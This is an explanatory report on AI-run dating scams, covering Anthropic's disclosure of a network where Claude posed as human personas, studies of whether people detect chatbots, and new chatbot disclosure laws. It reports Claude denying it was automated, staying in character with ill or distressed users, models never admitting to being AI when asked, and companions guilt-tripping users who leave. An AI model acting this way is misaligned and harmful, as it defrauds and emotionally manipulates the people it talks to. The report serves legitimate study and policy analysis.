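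Anthropic calls the network GTG-15001. It named some of the apps, including DORA, ROMI, LUMA and GRACECHAT, but not the studio. It did not consider the techniques new, because in 2025 it had found a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. GTG-15001 was much larger, and the business that ran the apps also controlled the personas and took the users' money.

### Who was in the feed

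Users swiped through profiles as on any dating app. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas, and the rest were real people, gig workers whom the studio had recruited by invitation. Users had no way to tell the two apart. If that description is complete, the feed contained no ordinary members, and two users looking for a date would never have seen each other.

Messages and matches used up a quota, which users refilled with coins they bought in the app. The studio's software also generated fake likes and profile visitors. As with JDI Dating's winks, these gave users a reason to come back and use more of their quota.

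The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos and video calls, and to take each relationship through a fixed sequence of stages.

The gig workers earned money for each message, video call and social media follow-back, and could withdraw it once they passed a low threshold. For messages, a weaker model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. The chosen reply replaced any automatic one from Claude, which suggests that Claude also answered for workers who were slow or away. If so, a user could have seen a real woman on video and later exchanged messages with Claude under her name.

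California's 2018 bot law is unclear about cases like the one in the workers' accounts, where a person sends every message but may not write any of them.

### Why the studio still needed people

A persona that only writes text can't take a live video call, and a match who keeps making excuses soon looks suspicious. An artificial voice would have been risky too. In the spoken-dialogue test in *Human or Machine?* (2026), people were correct about 73 per cent of the time when judging whether they were hearing a machine, better than most people do with text.

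Some romance scammers get around this with software that replaces the caller's face with another. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and most of those interviewed since mid-2024 described brief "verification" calls of this kind. But a person still has to make the call, so an operator that wants to offer live calls needs people available to make them.

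The studio mixed its workers into the same feed as the personas, so a video call with one worker could make the personas more believable too. If a user matched with five accounts at random, the chance that at least one was a worker was about 76 per cent (1 − 0.75⁵). After seeing one match live on video, he had some reason to think that the other four were real people who were just shy. When no worker was free, the software could show a pre-recorded "video" instead.

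*AI交友App詐騙* (林承志, 2026), a Taiwanese consumer guide to the case, warned that a live call proves only that a person took part in it. The call doesn't show who writes the messages or whether the person on the screen is earning money from the conversation.

The software also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic did not say what the studio did with this information, though an obvious use would be to hand those users to a human worker. A prosecutor could find the record as useful as the flag Ashley Madison put on its own fake accounts, because an operator that records which users are suspicious knows that the others believe the personas are real. Together with the order never to disclose, the record would help prove the intent that California's law requires.

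### Why Claude stayed in character

In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude answered as the persona. Anthropic says this happened because the studio's instructions looked like those for ordinary role-play or an AI companion, and no exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged. An honest companion app also gives the model a name and a life story and tells it to stay in character. These apps were deceptive because they advertised real people, and the advertising was not part of the conversation.

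Filters that check one message at a time have the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues tested three on 250 invented conversations from the early, friendly stages of a romance scam. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98 per cent of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2 per cent of the romance conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 19 per cent of the romance conversations, but always because of an innocent message, such as a playful compliment about somebody's awkwardness that it classed as harassment.

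Anthropic's explanation is convincing for everyday flirting but less so for some of the other exchanges the company found. A few users told a persona that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In a small number of sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied as the invented character. Those conversations contained enough to justify a different answer even on an app that didn't deceive its users.

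The instructions were also a clue, because an app has little need to hide that a companion is automated if its users already know. If a user sincerely asks whether he is talking to a bot, a false answer is itself deceptive, whatever the app's advertising said.

AI companies had reason to expect such answers. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona, then tested each model with five challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI. The researchers reported this to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in August 2025, eight months before the two weeks that Anthropic examined, which could matter if someone tried to hold a model's supplier liable. However, those models are now old, and Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the studio used.

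A supplier is more likely to find a network like this by comparing many accounts. The studio made that harder by getting access through resellers and spreading its work over throwaway accounts. It also disguised the apps to hide how they worked from app-store reviewers. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the studio and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

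### How much depends on Anthropic's account

All the figures for the network come from one company, Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), pointed out that no third party had verified them and that Anthropic had not given the users' ages or sexes, how much money they lost, or whether anyone had gone to the police. The studio has also not been named, which makes it hard to ask for its account.

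Anthropic was well placed to count the messages, since its own model wrote them, but it could not see what users spent. As 林承志 noted, the figure of 25,000 is the number of people who talked to a persona, and nobody has said how many of them paid. It is easily misread as the number of victims.

The case is also poor evidence of how common such apps are. *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes Anthropic's 154-page report as a collection of notable misuse cases found between December 2025 and August 2026, not a sample of how people use Claude. An operator that ran an open model on its own servers would not have appeared in the report.

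Press coverage has not yet filled these gaps. *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, adds comments from an FBI agent and the bureau's figure of nearly $1 billion in romance-scam losses last year, but both concern romance scams in general. *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, takes its headline from someone's impression of the personas. This adds a human reaction to a case otherwise known from message counts, and it can support the claim that the personas were convincing, but it can't confirm that there were 4,700 of them. The article's summary still credits Anthropic with discovering the network.

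Others could check parts of the account. Anthropic published the app names and several web addresses, and Apple and Google should have records of purchases through their stores.

### The work of 490 writers

At least 25,000 people received the 2.36 million messages, so the average user got at most about 94 in two weeks, or nearly seven a day. The average persona sent about 36 a day. A talkative person could easily send that many, so the pace of a single account would not have revealed that it was automated. Across the whole network, Claude averaged almost two messages a second around the clock.

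Paid writers sending one message a minute would have needed about 39,000 hours to write all the messages. A full-time writer works about 80 hours in two weeks, so the studio would have had to employ about 490 writers. The pace is assumed, and at half that pace the studio would have needed 980. But workers who only tap suggested replies might each send one every ten seconds, in which case about 82 people could have done the job. An operator can therefore save most of the labour even if a person sends every message.

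The network still used many people. If the feed's three-to-one ratio of personas to people also held for accounts overall, the studio had nearly 1,600 gig workers alongside its 4,700 personas. Anthropic did not say how many workers there were, and many may have worked only a few minutes a day.

The cost of a language model is harder to estimate. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. A short reply can cost more than its length suggests because the model must also read its instructions and the earlier conversation. The personas in an experiment by Gressel and colleagues wrote 10 to 30 words at a time, or roughly 30 tokens.

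The table assumes prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. These prices are illustrative, because Anthropic did not disclose the number of tokens or the version of Claude, and list prices differ between versions. The studio's resellers may also have charged it more or less than the list price.

| Who writes the 2.36 million messages | Cost per message | Cost for two weeks | Cost per user |
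|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers at $6 an hour, 60 messages an hour | 10 cents | $236,000 | $9.44 |
| Paid writers at $1 an hour, 60 messages an hour | 1.7 cents | $39,300 | $1.57 |
| Language model that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300, mostly reasoning | 1.35 cents | $31,900 | $1.27 |
| Language model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 30 | 0.35 cents | $8,100 | $0.33 |

Even on the more expensive assumption, token prices would have to be about seven times as high before the model cost as much as writers at $6 an hour. The costs are much closer at $1 an hour. That fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that trafficked workers in the scam compounds still cost less than a model. An operator that has to pay ordinary wages therefore has more reason to automate than the gangs do.

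In the first section's example, free users who heard from a fake persona paid an average of $2 each. Here, nearly every payment depended on the personas or the workers, so the full amount can be compared with the cost of the messages. Revenue of $2 per user would cover either of the model's costs in the table, or the writers at $1 an hour, but not the writers at $6. The studio also had to pay its gig workers and attract users, so this does not show that it made a profit.

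### Can people tell?

In a standard Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. A judge who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang, judges chose it as the human over the real person in 73 per cent of games. Without those instructions, judges chose it in 36 per cent. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent. The dating studio had also written a persona into its instructions.

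Judges mostly made small talk, as people do with a new match. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify the AI. Saying something odd or trying to override the model's instructions worked better, but few judges tried either, and few people would say odd things to someone they hoped to meet. Neither age nor frequent chatbot use made judges consistently more accurate.

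More time does not seem to help people spot a chatbot. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models also passed as human in 15-minute conversations. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran games in Finnish lasting 30 to 100 minutes, and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models learn from far less Finnish than English. Of the 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. There were too few games to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but enough to rule out a strong one.

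The Finnish judges often relied on writing style, taking colloquial words and missing commas as signs of a person. Judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked better. A user who looks for spelling mistakes as a sign of a real person may therefore be using the test that a model passes most easily.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older and much larger experiment in which judges did somewhat better. More than 1.5 million players each chatted with one partner for two minutes and guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a bot.

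Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Only 13 of 20 friends and colleagues picked the real person, too few to distinguish from guessing. The team also cites research in which imitations of a particular person fooled strangers much more easily than acquaintances. Fooling a dating app user is easier than fooling a friend, because the user has never met the person the AI is supposed to be.

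Unlike users of the studio's apps, these judges knew that a machine might be writing to them. The apps had told users that everyone was human, so users were presumably less alert. But users had days to notice something and could ask for a photograph or a call. The results would be most useful in court against an operator who argued that any reasonable user would have recognised the bots, because people who were trying to recognise them often failed.

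### A week of messages

In a test closer to a dating app, Gressel and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in support. Both partners followed similar plans based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship to friendship. The agent's software added small typing errors and delayed its replies so that instant answers would not give it away.

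At the end of the week, the volunteers trusted the model significantly more than the person (p = 0.007). Each partner had also asked them to install a harmless app, which 46 per cent did for the model and 18 per cent for the person.

Those percentages represent ten people and four people in a group of 22. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred the tool itself. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, not experienced scammers or paid writers. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest. The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but weaker evidence that it is more persuasive than a professional.

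Another result may matter more to an operator that charges for messages. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the model, although the researchers had asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. One described it as "almost addictive". A model can reply at any time and always seem interested, while a human partner has other things to do. If users behaved the same way on an app with a quota, they would run out of free messages sooner. The volunteers paid nothing, though, so the study can't show how many would have bought more.

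Some volunteers became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know too much. One asked their partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the conversation went on.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. The week of messages may also have contained real clues that the volunteers had no reason to put together while they believed both partners were people. If so, even a general notice that some profiles are AI could help dating app users, though they might still misidentify some. The newer models in the Turing tests may leave fewer clues.

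### Invented women in the advertisements

Operators and their partners can also use AI to attract people to a site. In *Fauxmantic Overtures*, a March 2026 report for the research company Graphika, le Roux described a network of social media accounts that promoted 26 dating-themed websites with AI-made or AI-altered pictures of attractive people. According to the report, the network included 43 Facebook accounts, groups and pages, one with 342,000 followers, as well as accounts on Instagram, TikTok and other services. Captions gave the pictured person's supposed home, interests and ideal partner, often with a link to a site where users could apparently contact her.

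The 26 sites were not working dating services and redirected anyone who tried to register to one of ten other sites. Graphika used the ten sites' legal notices, source code and redirects to link them to a Delaware company, SuccessfulMatch.com, Inc., and also connected that company with a software developer in China.

This is good evidence that somebody used invented people to bring customers to those ten sites, but weaker evidence of who did it. The company pays outside affiliates for successful sign-ups, even if the user never finds the woman he signed up to meet, so affiliates have their own reason to invent attractive women. Graphika thought that some of the 26 sites probably belonged to this affiliate programme and might not be under the company's control.

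Graphika also did not test who writes the messages on the ten sites. App reviewers complained of scammers there, but scammers can be outsiders, as on Match.com. The pictures could have led users to real members, an operator's own personas, or both. To find out, an investigator would have to join the sites, message the profiles there and see who replies.

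## New disclosure laws for chatbots and companions, 2025–2026

By April 2026, when Anthropic counted the Claude personas on DORA, ROMI and the studio's other dating apps, New York and California required operators of AI companions to disclose that users were not talking to a human. Maine had a broader rule for chatbots in commerce. Legislators wrote the companion laws mainly for products that customers know are artificial, but the laws also fit dating personas presented as human quite well. Unlike California's 2018 bot law, none of these three laws requires proof that the operator meant to mislead.

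More states have followed, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve companion laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

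### New York: every companion, every user

New York's *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to notify users clearly and conspicuously, at the beginning of any interaction, that they are not communicating with a human, even if they already know. The operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The opening notice can be spoken or written and need not appear more than once a day.

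An earlier bill from the New York State Senate would have prescribed the wording of the disclosure, in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type, and required operators to add that the companion was "unable to feel human emotion". It would also have let people sue if a violation led to certain kinds of harm. Legislators dropped both the prescribed wording and the right to sue. Operators can now choose their own wording, and a companion that tells an adult "I miss you" does not contradict anything the operator has to disclose.

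The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) limits the law to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and lists three things the system must do:

- remember earlier conversations or preferences to personalise later ones
- ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt
- keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life

Customer service bots, research and efficiency tools, and systems for internal business use are exempt. The definition applies whether or not the operator calls its product a companion, so a dating persona that remembers a man's divorce and asks how he is coping would qualify. An operator could avoid the definition by removing one of the three features, but a persona that didn't remember earlier conversations would sell few messages.

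Only the attorney general can enforce the rule, and the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* section sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day. If a court counted one violation a day for the whole dating studio, the maximum for the two weeks Anthropic examined would be $210,000, or $8.40 for each of the 25,000 users. If it counted each of 20 apps separately, the maximum would be $4.2 million.

### California: only when people would be misled

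California nearly adopted the same rule. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version of the bill, describes a duty to disclose before any interaction and every three hours after that. That version also required operators to take reasonable steps against emotional manipulation meant to keep users engaged. By 4 September, according to a later analysis from the Legislature, the duty to disclose applied only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot was human.

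The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, keeps that condition and contains no general rule against emotional manipulation. The change made little difference for hidden dating personas, since an operator that advertises real women can hardly argue that no reasonable person would be misled. It probably removed the duty to give adults further notice for openly labelled companions such as Replika.

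SB 243 defines a companion chatbot more broadly than New York does. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It does not have to ask unprompted questions. The law exempts customer service and business tools, video game characters limited to replies about the game, and simple voice assistants.

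Californians injured by a violation of SB 243 can also sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A man who spent $40 on coins to write to an undisclosed persona could seek $1,000 for a single violation. The law does not specify whether each persona, conversation or message counts as a separate violation.

### Maine and Utah

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids anyone to use a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with consumers in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are engaging with a human. A business can avoid liability by giving clear and conspicuous notice. The law does not mention companionship, specify when the notice must appear, or require reminders.

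The words about other technology matter for dating sites because they cover crude scripts as well as language models. A violation counts as a breach of Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act. When a committee unanimously approved the bill, the Maine House Democrats emphasised in *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers* that the state could take offenders to court.

MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) lists Utah, California, Colorado and Maine among the states with general chatbot disclosure rules. Unlike Maine's, Utah's main rule, as amended in 2025, requires a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this when the customer clearly asks. In some high-risk conversations, people in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked. Utah's consumer-protection agency can fine a business up to $2,500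 per violation.

A duty to answer truthfully does not help users who never ask whether they are talking to a machine, but it protects those who do ask, a situation the other laws largely do not address. New York's law does not expressly forbid a companion from claiming to be human between notices. Meta's character Max told a reporter that it was "the real deal" in a chat that carried an AI label. That might satisfy New York's rule and still break Utah's if the conversation were part of a sale.

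### Reminders in the other states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares eleven states, which differ on how often chatbots must repeat their disclosures. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island follow New York in requiring a reminder every three hours for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require this only for minors, as SB 243 did. Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

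Oregon will let users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The firm also describes a narrower Tennessee law, in effect since July 2026, that forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. That law directly addresses therapist characters that invent licence numbers, like those on Meta's and Character.AI's services.

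Congress has not passed a national rule, though pending federal proposals include restrictions on chatbots, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so operators that dislike the state laws may hope the federal government will help remove them.

### Stricter rules for children

New York and California both passed tougher laws for users under 18 in the autumn of 2026. Governor Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion features from 1 January 2027. Chatbots may not pretend to be human to a child, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and providers must check users' ages. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, to make them feel guilty and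 stay longer.

New York's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $25,000, and the state will set up a website for complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a court could also shut a chatbot down or order data destroyed. For a large company, those orders would probably be more serious than the fine.

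California's version is Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as though they were necessary to keep the relationship going
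- expressing romantic interest

Operators must also tell children, in suitable wording, that the companion is AI, and repeat the notice during long conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that an operator that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who has suffered actual harm can sue, but a purely financial loss must exceed $1,000. The anonymous question apps typically charge $10 a week, so a child would have to pay for almost two years to reach that figure.

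The law may also leave California without a reminder rule for minors for six months. It deletes the notice and three-hourly reminder that SB 243 required for known minors. It sets no later date for the deletion, which would therefore probably take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California bills signed in 2026 do. The new notices for children start only on 1 July 2027. Until then, operators must still disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would think it was human. Another bill, SB 300, would amend the same section, but it was still before a committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

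Business groups objected mainly to the burden. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the bill too prescriptive, and a start-up group complained of disproportionate costs. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits until 2032, but not from its rules about what a companion may tell a child.

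### Europe, South Korea and China

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. People must get the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction.

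As adopted, the act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Article 50 does not require reminders. The act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so a JDI-style script would probably fall outside it. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices would still apply. The European Commission has planned a separate Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, but it is not yet law.

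South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative AI. Violators can be fined up to 30 million won (about $22,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law would not have covered the fake women's accounts on Techlabs' dating apps, because employees operated them.

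In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft measures specifically for human-like AI services. Providers would have to tell users they are interacting with AI and prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers of emotional companions would also have to offer an easy way to leave and not obstruct users who want to go. Of the texts discussed here, this draft deals most directly with the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues measured, because it covers adults as well as children.

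The table compares the main rules that legislatures had adopted.

| Law | Who must disclose | When the duty applies | Timing and reminders | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Operator | Every AI companion | At the start, then every three hours | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Operator | A reasonable person would think the companion human | No set time; no reminders for adults | Injured users; at least $1,000 per violation |
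| Maine chatbot law | Anyone using the technology in trade | A reasonable consumer may think it human | No set time; no reminders | Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Utah general rule | Business using generative AI | A customer clearly asks | When asked | State agency; up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York minors' law, from January 2027 | Operator | User under 18 | Ban on pretending to be human | Attorney general; up to $25,000, shutdown or data destruction |
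| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Operator that admits children | User under 18 | Notice repeated in long conversations | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child; harmed children |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Provider | Unless the use of AI is obvious | By the first interaction; no reminders | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Business offering the service | Generative AI in the service | In advance; no reminders | Up to 30 million won |

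### Four services under the new laws

Suppose four services have adult customers in California, New York and Maine. The first is a dating site whose scripted profiles carry a tiny symbol, like JDI's. The second uses the same scripted profiles without the symbol. The third mixes AI personas with real workers, as Anthropic described. The fourth is a labelled companion chatbot that pleads with users who say goodbye.

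| Conduct | California's 2018 bot law | SB 243 | New York companion law | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted messages, tiny symbol | Yes, if prosecutors prove intent | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Scripted messages, no mark | Yes, if prosecutors prove intent | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| AI persona posing as a member | Yes, if prosecutors prove intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker who taps AI-written replies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
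| Labelled companion that pleads | No | No | No, if it gives the notices | No |

A site that marks its fake profiles only with a symbol users are unlikely to notice has not given clear and conspicuous notice, so under Maine's law it would be in almost the same position as a site that disclosed nothing. The companion laws probably don't apply, because the site sends prewritten messages on a timer, which don't adapt to the user or draw on past conversations. If the site replaced the symbol with a plain label on each message, it would comply with Maine's law and could keep charging for replies.

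Only Maine's law easily covers an unmarked script. California's 2018 law covers it too, but only if a prosecutor can prove intent. In New York, the attorney general would have to rely on general consumer law. Most of the new rules don't cover scripts, the oldest and cheapest form of the practice, because legislators were thinking about language models.

When a service mixes AI personas with human workers, the AI personas break all three newer laws. A general warning at registration that some profiles are AI would not satisfy New York's law, which requires a notice at the beginning of each companion interaction. It might not satisfy California's either, since the notice there must identify the companion chatbot as artificial. The more lenient order against JDI allowed a general disclosure before enrolment.

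The gig workers who tap to send AI-written replies are harder to classify. A human chooses each message, but software writes it, so New York's notice that "you are not communicating with a human" would be at best half true. If software answers whenever the worker is away, the duty to notify may begin in the middle of a conversation, after the user has seen the woman on video.

An operator could deliberately use this uncertainty by hiring tappers so that it could argue that no bot ever spoke to anyone. At $6 an hour, the 82 or so full-time tappers estimated in the previous section would have added only about $39,000 to the studio's model charges for the two weeks, or $1.57 per user.

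None of these laws covers human writers who work without AI. Even Maine's broad wording depends on a false belief that the consumer is dealing with a human. A man who writes to "HeidiHi" and gets an answer from a freelancer is right that he is dealing with a human, though he is deceived about who it is. General rules against deception still apply to the freelancer's employer.

A companion chatbot with the required label and notices can tell an adult "Please don't leave, I need you!" without breaking any of the laws in the table above. California dropped a provision on emotional manipulation that might have covered such messages.

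If said to a child, the same sentence would conflict with Adam's Law in two ways, because it claims an emotion and discourages a break. The more effective promise of "one more thing" claims no emotion, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the rule about breaks and show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures, which a single bad reply might not prove. Washington will also restrict manipulative techniques from 2027, but IAPP notes that this rule, too, protects only minors.

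### Do reminders help?

Assembly member Alex Bores defended New York's reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. Bores accepted that users know they are talking to AI, but argued that they gradually begin to treat it as human. He said a reminder "interrupts that process" before they become attached.

By contrast, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a 2026 opinion article, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, that isolated people may feel even more alone when reminded that their main source of support is not a person. Some users also confide in a chatbot because it is not human, so the reminder gives them no new information and may not weaken their attachment.

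Neither side has tested the three-hour notice. The evidence on ordinary labels gives the sceptics some support, since almost everyone in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* knew without a label that they were talking to a chatbot. The man in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who was moved by a companion he knew to be virtual had no false belief for a reminder to correct. His case does not rule out Bores's theory, because people can benefit from being reminded of something they already know.

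The possible harm also depends on when the notice appears. It is unlikely to upset many people at the start of the day, but it could be cruel in the middle of a conversation about suicide, and New York's rule makes no exception for such conversations. An operator could soften the effect by combining the notice with a referral to a crisis line, which the companion laws already require operators to provide for.

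Many users will rarely see the later reminders. Someone in New York who chats with a companion for 20 minutes, six times a day, spends two hours with it but may get only the first notice. For users of the studio's dating apps, the first notice would have mattered far more than any repetition, because they would have learned something they did not know. In California, Adam's Law will limit children to one-hour sessions by default, so a reminder every three hours would never reach them unless a parent changed the setting.

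Oregon's and Washington's laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Only Washington's requires reminders for adults. If companies shared their data, researchers could compare how long adults in the two states talked to the same companion before and after that date, and survey them about loneliness. Companies might prevent this comparison by giving everyone Washington's reminders, which would be simpler than treating the states differently.

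### Laws that the worst offenders ignore

A common complaint about disclosure rules is that only honest companies obey them, and the dating studio's efforts to hide its bots support that complaint. New York's law had been in effect for months, and a bigger fine probably would not have persuaded the studio to put a notice above each chat. Meanwhile, an honest companion company must interrupt customers who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

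The main reply is that the law can make offenders easier to prosecute even if it does not make them disclose. Under New York's companion law, a prosecutor has to show that the service provided an AI companion to a New Yorker and did not give the notice. She does not need internal emails about what the operator intended. An investigator can document the missing notice by joining the app and recording the screen.

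Not having to prove intent is a real advantage, but SB 243 and Maine's law offer it too, without a flat duty. Their test is what a reasonable person would believe, which is easy to establish when an app advertises real women. New York's flat duty helps more when the operator has a half-plausible excuse, such as a clause in its terms or a label that the companion later contradicts, because it limits the dispute to the notice and avoids a long argument about what users should have understood.

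The prosecutor must still prove that a machine was writing, which may be the hardest part, since people often failed to recognise a machine even when they were looking for one. Proof is likely to come from a supplier's records, as in Anthropic's case, or from the operator's own database, as at Ashley Madison. An operator that runs an open model on its own servers and keeps few records could evade a flat duty to disclose nearly as easily as it could hide its intent.

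The new laws are therefore most likely to influence companies with a known address and something to lose. Avid, Techlabs and JDI have been among these companies, so the effect could be considerable. A studio that nobody has publicly named is less likely to be one of them.

Legislators could avoid the question of whether a machine wrote a message by changing what operators must disclose. The JDI order forbade the company to misrepresent that messages came "from the actual people depicted". A statute with the same wording would apply whether the message came from a script, a language model or a freelancer tapping suggested replies. The prosecutor would only have to show that the woman in the photograph had not written it. The statute would also cover chatters on OnlyFans, who write with the creator's consent, so legislators would have to decide whether that consent should affect the protection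 given to paying fans.

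## Who can be made to pay, as the law stands in December 2026

A user who paid to write to an invented woman could seek money from the operator, its executives, the people who wrote the messages, the supplier of the language model, the app store or the payment processor. The operator is liable for its own deception, but the companies that served it are generally liable only if they knew, or should have known, what it was doing.

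### The operator and the lost refunds

The FTC can sue an operator for deception as easily as it could in 2014, but it now has more trouble getting users their money back. Its early dating cases relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a federal court directly for a "permanent injunction", an order to stop. From the late 1970s, the FTC also used the section to win refunds, which its text does not mention.

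The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a case about payday loans. Scott Tucker's companies lent money online, and a customer who borrowed $300 seemed to owe $390. The fine print renewed the loan automatically, which could raise the total to $975. A trial court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that Section 13(b) addresses future conduct and does not authorise refunds. Congress had allowed refunds under strict conditions in another part of the act, Section 19, and would hardly have done so if the FTC could already get them without conditions.

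The FTC received $828,500 in its settlement with Ashley Madison. If a similar case arose today and the company refused to settle, the FTC would have no direct way to claim that amount.

When an operator breaks an FTC rule, the agency still has a quick route to court under Section 19 of the FTC Act (OpenJurist, *15 USC 57b*). A breach of the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) counts as a rule violation. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Christopher Mufarrige (2026), who runs the agency's consumer-protection bureau, said a single ROSCA case, against Amazon, brought in $2.5 billion, more than $1.5 billion of it for consumers.

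Whether ROSCA applies depends on how the operator charges. It covers subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels, as JDI Dating's did. It probably doesn't cover the sale of a bundle of coins, however false the messages that led to it, because the customer agrees to a single payment and decides whether to buy more when the coins run out. The dating studio that Anthropic exposed sold coin refills, so the FTC might find it harder to recover money from that studio than from a subscription site.

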